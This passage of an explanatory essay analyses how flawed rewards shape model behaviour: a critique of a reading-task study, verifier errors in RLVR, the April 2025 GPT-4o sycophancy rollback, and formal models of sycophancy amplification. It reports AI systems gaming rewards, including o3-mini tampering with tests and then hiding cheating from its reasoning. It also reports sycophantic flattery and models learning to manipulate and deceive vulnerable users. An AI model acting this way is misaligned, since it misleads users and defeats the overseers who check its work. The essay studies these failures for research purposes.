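Still, the simulation understates what rushed raters can do. Unlike the reward model, they can search the passage for a quotation or notice that an argument contradicts the opening paragraph. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model hadn't read the whole story, but as Chandna and colleagues point out, they had other help, including debates between opposing sides and the check on quotations.

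Truncation may well be common, but a developer who knew that it made most questions unanswerable would fix it or choose shorter texts. The paper did not mention the truncation or the missing story, and it contrasted its pipeline, which it called standard, with studies that had engineered bad behaviour. The critics are right that this was misleading for the reading task. Their experiment doesn't show that people were never misled, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

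### Which level failed

If the critics are right about the reading task, much of the pressure towards misleading arguments came from the learned reward, and better raters wouldn't have removed it. Suppose the raters in the invented table approved every right answer and no wrong one. A reward model without the story would then score polished and clumsy arguments the same, at 50%, so it would stop favouring polish but still couldn't reward correctness. Giving the reward model the story is easier than finding perfect raters, and it would be enough to put right answers ahead of wrong ones even with the original raters.

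Human error is still needed to explain part of the result, because the evaluators in the final test had the passage and still approved more wrong answers after training. The reward model didn't have the passage, so the policy learned to produce arguments that satisfied a judge that couldn't check anything. These arguments also persuaded the evaluators, who could check a little. Because the missing passage contributed to the 24-point rise in false positives, the full rise doesn't measure how strongly human error corrupts ordinary RLHF.

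Xu argues that when several kinds of behaviour earn nearly the same reward, a slight change in the reward can make the best policy jump from one kind to another. He uses the reading result as an example, presenting it as a jump from faithful answers to persuasive ones under a reward that copies human biases. The missing story suggests a simpler reason for the near-tie. Without the story, the reward model had little basis for scoring right answers above wrong ones, so persuasiveness determined which scored higher.

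The programming result is better evidence about human weakness. Its reward was modelled on how the evaluators check programs, which is to write a few simple tests and trust the outcome. The policy learned to pass simple tests, including unseen ones, and people approved more faulty programs. The learned reward was wrong mostly in the same places as people. But the training used no human judgement, and the claim about people depends on ten students, so the experiment is worth repeating with more evaluators and complete problem descriptions.

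### Training directly on the answer key

Wen and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment without the imitation raters, training the policies on the answer key and the full set of APPS tests instead. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imitation rewards. A developer who compared the policies only by human approval could therefore have preferred the one trained on the worse reward.

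People reacted differently to the two tasks. In programming, they became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. In reading, they often found the policy's explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counts as disapproval. The answer key scores only the choice of answer, so training gave the policy no incentive to explain its answers well. This is a drawback of such a narrow answer key, since someone who asks a question about a long document usually wants a reason they can check as well as the right answer.

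If these runs also used the shortened passages, the policy could still improve its accuracy once the reward depended on accuracy. Leaving the story out of the reward model's input would then matter more than cutting text from the policy's prompt. The gain can't have been large, though, if the rough ceiling of 56% or 57% is right.

### What automatic checks still get wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks on a large scale, and researchers call the checking program a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, observes that researchers often treat these checks as exact. It defines two error rates, where $r^*$ is the reward the designer intends and $\tilde r$ the one the verifier gives:

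$$\rho^{+} = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^{-} = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The first is the rate at which wrong outputs pass and the second the rate at which right ones fail. If errors depend on nothing except whether the output is right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^{+} + (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\, r^*$$

With $\rho^{+} = 10\%$ and $\rho^{-} = 20\%$, wrong outputs receive an average reward of 0.1 and right ones 0.8. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right outputs still receive more on average, much as they do when raters make only random mistakes.

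Real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of output. The two-test reward for programs was a verifier of this kind, and it differed from the full APPS suite only in running fewer tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies this weakness in tests that developers already use. The wrong programs in that study read as honest attempts, with no tricks, and they pass because the tests check too little.

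In theory, training with a KL penalty shouldn't change the ratio of right answers to wrong ones that pass. Both earn a reward of 1, so the optimal policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the initial policy answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time and gives a wrong answer that passes 4% of the time. The ratio stays at four wrong answers to one right answer however far training goes, so accuracy can't exceed 20%. Sampling answers until one passes has the same limit, however much computation is used.

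Actual training can do worse than this. In the simple model of policy-gradient training that Shang and colleagues analysed, an answer's logit grows in proportion to how often the policy already writes it. Suppose the policy writes the right answer 5% of the time and a wrong answer that the verifier also accepts 30% of the time. The rest of its output is spread evenly over 65 answers that the verifier rejects. The average reward is 0.35, and the right answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.03 while the accepted wrong answer's grows at 0.20. Because probabilities must add up to 100%, the share of right answers begins to fall, even though the verifier accepts every right answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise derives conditions under which the average reward rises while correctness declines.

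Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, training withstands verifier noise of up to 20%, and any reward hacking was already present in the base model. In the other, training amplifies small traces of hacking, and systematic errors can delay learning or make it collapse. According to the paper, either can happen because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one prompt may carry over to others. If most verifiers reject a shortcut, training discourages it everywhere, but if many accept it, success on one prompt encourages it on the rest.

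Xu recounts an experiment in which OpenAI trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether tests passed. The model learned to tamper with the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. A stronger grader that penalised tampering prevented this. In a related experiment, researchers penalised the model whenever its written reasoning revealed cheating. The model solved more tasks honestly than before, but it also learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

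Developers can look for such weaknesses before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing verifiers, which means feeding them many unusual inputs to see what they wrongly accept, and comparing lenient versions with stricter ones. In its tests on mathematics, code and structured commands to software tools, optimising against verifiers with realistic bugs produced behaviour that earned high rewards but was seldom correct. Auditing outputs during training can also help. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports that corrections based on audits reduced hacking and raised correctness in simple one-step problems.

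An audit needs its own standard of correctness. *Checking the Checkers* gives the example of a policy that reaches a right answer by faulty steps. The verifier should accept this answer if the designer wants only correct final answers, but accepting it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. Checking the final answer more strictly won't catch that false positive.

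## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

No program can check whether a chatbot gave good advice about a quarrel or a business plan, so developers still depend on people's reactions to such answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly because users in a trial had liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of the update. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about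 24 hours.

OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

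OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, had given a simpler explanation, that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

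Neither account gives the weights of the signals or the result of training without the thumbs ratings, so these ratings plausibly caused much of the flattery, but this is an inference.

It's also unclear how new it was for OpenAI to use thumbs data as a reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called any use of thumbs-up data risky and understood the May account to mean that OpenAI had never before added a reward based on thumbs data. But in April, OpenAI had described thumbs ratings as part of how it generally teaches models to apply the Model Spec. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

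### Why the tests didn't stop the release

OpenAI tested the update's behaviour in three main ways. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this one felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

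OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The company had to decide whether to release the model when its metrics were good but a few testers were uneasy. OpenAI says it released the model because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weak evidence because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had been trained partly to earn better thumbs ratings. If a more useful model and a merely more flattering one would each raise approval in nine trials out of ten, a rise in approval gives the developer no reason to think that the model is more useful. Casper and colleagues' general objection to judging RLHF by human approval applies closely to this case.

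The expert testers relied on their own taste and on the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. That may be why they noticed something that did not show up in the approval figures.

### How often agreement beats correction

Researchers had warned about sycophancy well before 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers.

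To see whether human ratings encourage this, they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each reply was. They fitted a model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Raters favored truthful replies, but they also favored replies that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the best predictors of their choice. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

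In each prompt of a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for comments. The researchers used the reward model from Claude 2's training to compare two kinds of correction with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user.

| Comparison | How often the reward model preferred the sycophantic answer |
|---|---|
| Against a bare correction | 95% |
| Against a correction with an explanation, for the hardest misconceptions | 45% |

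The 95% figure is less alarming than it looks. A bare correction gives no details, so much of the preference may have been for a fuller answer. Explained corrections make a fairer comparison, and the reward model usually preferred them to the sycophantic answers. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 candidates.

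Sharma and colleagues showed the same persuasive answers and explained corrections to crowdworkers, with five people judging each pair. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They couldn't look anything up. Since they weren't the users who held the false belief, they had no personal reason to resent the correction, so their mistakes are closer to those of the raters who missed errors in assertive answers.

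Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling reduced some forms of it, but during reinforcement learning Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

### When optimisation makes a model more sycophantic

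*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows what determines which of these outcomes occurs. Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt, and each possible answer either endorses or corrects it. Let $p$ be the share of endorsing answers under the initial policy.

Under the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Let $m_1$ be the average of this factor over the endorsing answers and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones, both weighted by the initial policy. Before rescaling, the endorsing answers have a total weight of $p\,m_1$ and the correcting ones $(1-p)\,m_0$. The new share of endorsing answers is therefore

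$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

and subtracting the old share gives

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Everything on the right except $m_1 - m_0$ is positive, so sycophancy on this prompt rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. The numerator is the covariance between endorsing the belief and the factor $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, and Shapira and colleagues state the general result in terms of this covariance. The term $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the initial policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so sycophancy changes little on facts that the model already answers consistently.

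When the KL penalty is strong, $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is roughly $1 + \hat r/\beta$, so the condition for sycophancy to rise is roughly that endorsing answers score higher on average than corrections. With a weaker penalty, a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

In an invented example, 30% of the initial policy's answers endorse the false belief. Every correction scores 1. Of the endorsing answers, 80% are clumsy and score 0, and 20% are charming and score 3, so endorsing answers average 0.6.

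| Penalty strength $\beta$ | $m_1$ (endorsing) | $m_0$ (correcting) | Endorsing answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 29% |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.65 | 31% |
| 1 | 4.82 | 2.72 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 81.5 | 7.39 | 83% |

Training reduces sycophancy at first, as a developer who compared only the average scores would expect, but stronger optimisation leads the model to give charming, sycophantic answers.

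The scores come from raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model describes those choices exactly, the average score of endorsing answers minus the average score of corrections equals the average log-odds that a rater prefers an endorsing answer to a correction. Endorsement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower average score. Suppose raters prefer each of nine endorsing answers to a correction 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, which is offensively wrong, only 1% of the time. Endorsement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections get the higher average score.

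### Reward models that favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers meant to support the user had the higher average score.

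They then ran best-of-n sampling with a separate policy. Sycophancy rose with the number of answers the policy chose from on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and fell on the rest. A version of the policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before reinforcement learning.

The direction of these changes supports the theory. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because instructions to support the user can also change an answer's tone and length, and the experiments didn't control for either. The reward models were also small, at most about 7 billion parameters. On most prompts the gap favoured correction, so RLHF does not always amplify sycophancy.

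As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, this is 0.57 points, which brings the share of endorsing answers back to 30%. Among policies no more sycophantic than the initial one, the resulting policy is the closest, by KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced.

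The penalty doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before training. It also doesn't change how endorsing answers rank against each other, so in the example the charming ones still grow from 20% to 83% of endorsing answers. A false answer is then more likely to be a persuasive one. To use the penalty, developers would need a detector that recognises false beliefs and endorsement, and training against an imperfect detector risks overoptimisation. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

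### Annotators and users

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are judging answers to their own questions, whereas paid annotators usually judge answers to somebody else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that feedback from the person who wrote the prompt produces more sycophantic models, because that person is more likely to hold any mistaken belief it contains.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three preference datasets. In the table, the overall lead is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same figure for conversations in which the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

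| Dataset | Who chose | Overall lead | Lead on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, told to choose as if the request were theirs | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall figures don't support the conjecture, since the crowdworkers favoured agreeable answers slightly more than the users did. Much of that preference was legitimate, because the user was often right. But when people made an invalid claim about morals or about their dealings with others, the users favoured agreement far more than either group of paid raters did. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of judging answers to one's own questions. A direct test would show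 the same pairs of answers to the person who asked and to an independent rater.

Another weakness of thumbs ratings is that users normally rate a single answer, while annotators see two side by side. A user who might have preferred an honest answer to a flattering one never gets to compare them.

A model can also learn to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

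A model can gain approval by manipulating only vulnerable users, and a trial might miss it. As an invented example, suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and an honest answer gets a thumbs-up from half of all users. A manipulative answer gets one from 90% of vulnerable users but only 20% of others. If the model manipulated everybody, approval would fall from 50% to 21.4%. If it manipulated only the vulnerable users, approval would rise to 50.8%, and a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement.

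Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that the incentive exists but not how strong it is among real people. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports any targeting by GPT-4o. Its flattery was obvious enough that the company recognised the problem within two days of the full release. Targeted manipulation might not have been noticed so quickly.

### Approval as a stand-in for users' interests

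The true reward here is how well an answer serves the user, and the human reward is the user's rating. The people in the A/B test seemed to like the updated model, so there is no sign that training relied on a wrong estimate of their immediate approval. The failure came mainly from evaluation error, the difference between users' approval and their interests, so a more accurate model of the thumbs ratings would have produced the same failure.

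The complaints after release complicate this a little. If users soon disliked the model, their first ratings were a poor guide even to their own later opinion, as with the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

A competing explanation is that the fault lay in how OpenAI combined its reward signals. Every signal has flaws, and a biased one can do little damage as long as stronger signals oppose it. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher.

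| Change to the reward | Lead of the honest answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Add the thumbs signal at a weight of 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Halve the weight of the primary signal | 0.15 |
| Both | −0.05 |

One possible explanation is that each change was harmless alone, but together they rewarded flattery. This matches OpenAI's statement that the changes looked beneficial individually but weakened the primary reward signal in combination. If this explanation is right, developers can use thumbs ratings safely at a low enough weight.

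The two readings are compatible, because user approval favours flattery but that preference does damage only when approval has enough weight. Without OpenAI's figures, outsiders can't tell how close the previous model was to the weight at which the damage starts. OpenAI A/B tested the combined model before releasing it, and the result was favourable because the test measured approval. A poor choice of weights therefore doesn't explain the release.

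### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try models early, and announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests address the failure most directly, if they measure whether agreement was warranted rather than whether people liked it. OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, which is still a form of approval.

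If developers replace user ratings with an AI judge, the judge's instructions can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, under 20 such rules and under 20 that favoured the opposite of each value. Models trained under the first set endorsed or failed to challenge claims that called for correction 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the second set. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had selected values likely to produce it. Rules for randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

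They also measured sycophancy in 14 finished models, the newest from early 2026, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test has 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a false, contested or unverifiable claim. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near zero. The lowest rates suggest that developers can largely prevent this kind of sycophancy, at least in single messages, but many models still fall short. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did the work at Meta, which made two of the models.

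Putting a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This is a reason for caution about one of OpenAI's responses in April 2025, which was to offer more personalisation. Like a profile, a user's choice of chatbot personality can indicate which answers they would like to hear, although the two aren't the same.

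The invented users also varied in how open they seemed to disagreement. Averaged over the 14 models, inappropriate agreement was 14.0% with the most open users and 34.2% with the least open. In the preference datasets, the preference for agreeable answers was also stronger when users seemed closed to disagreement. These users' ratings are therefore the least likely to show a developer that a model has stopped correcting them.
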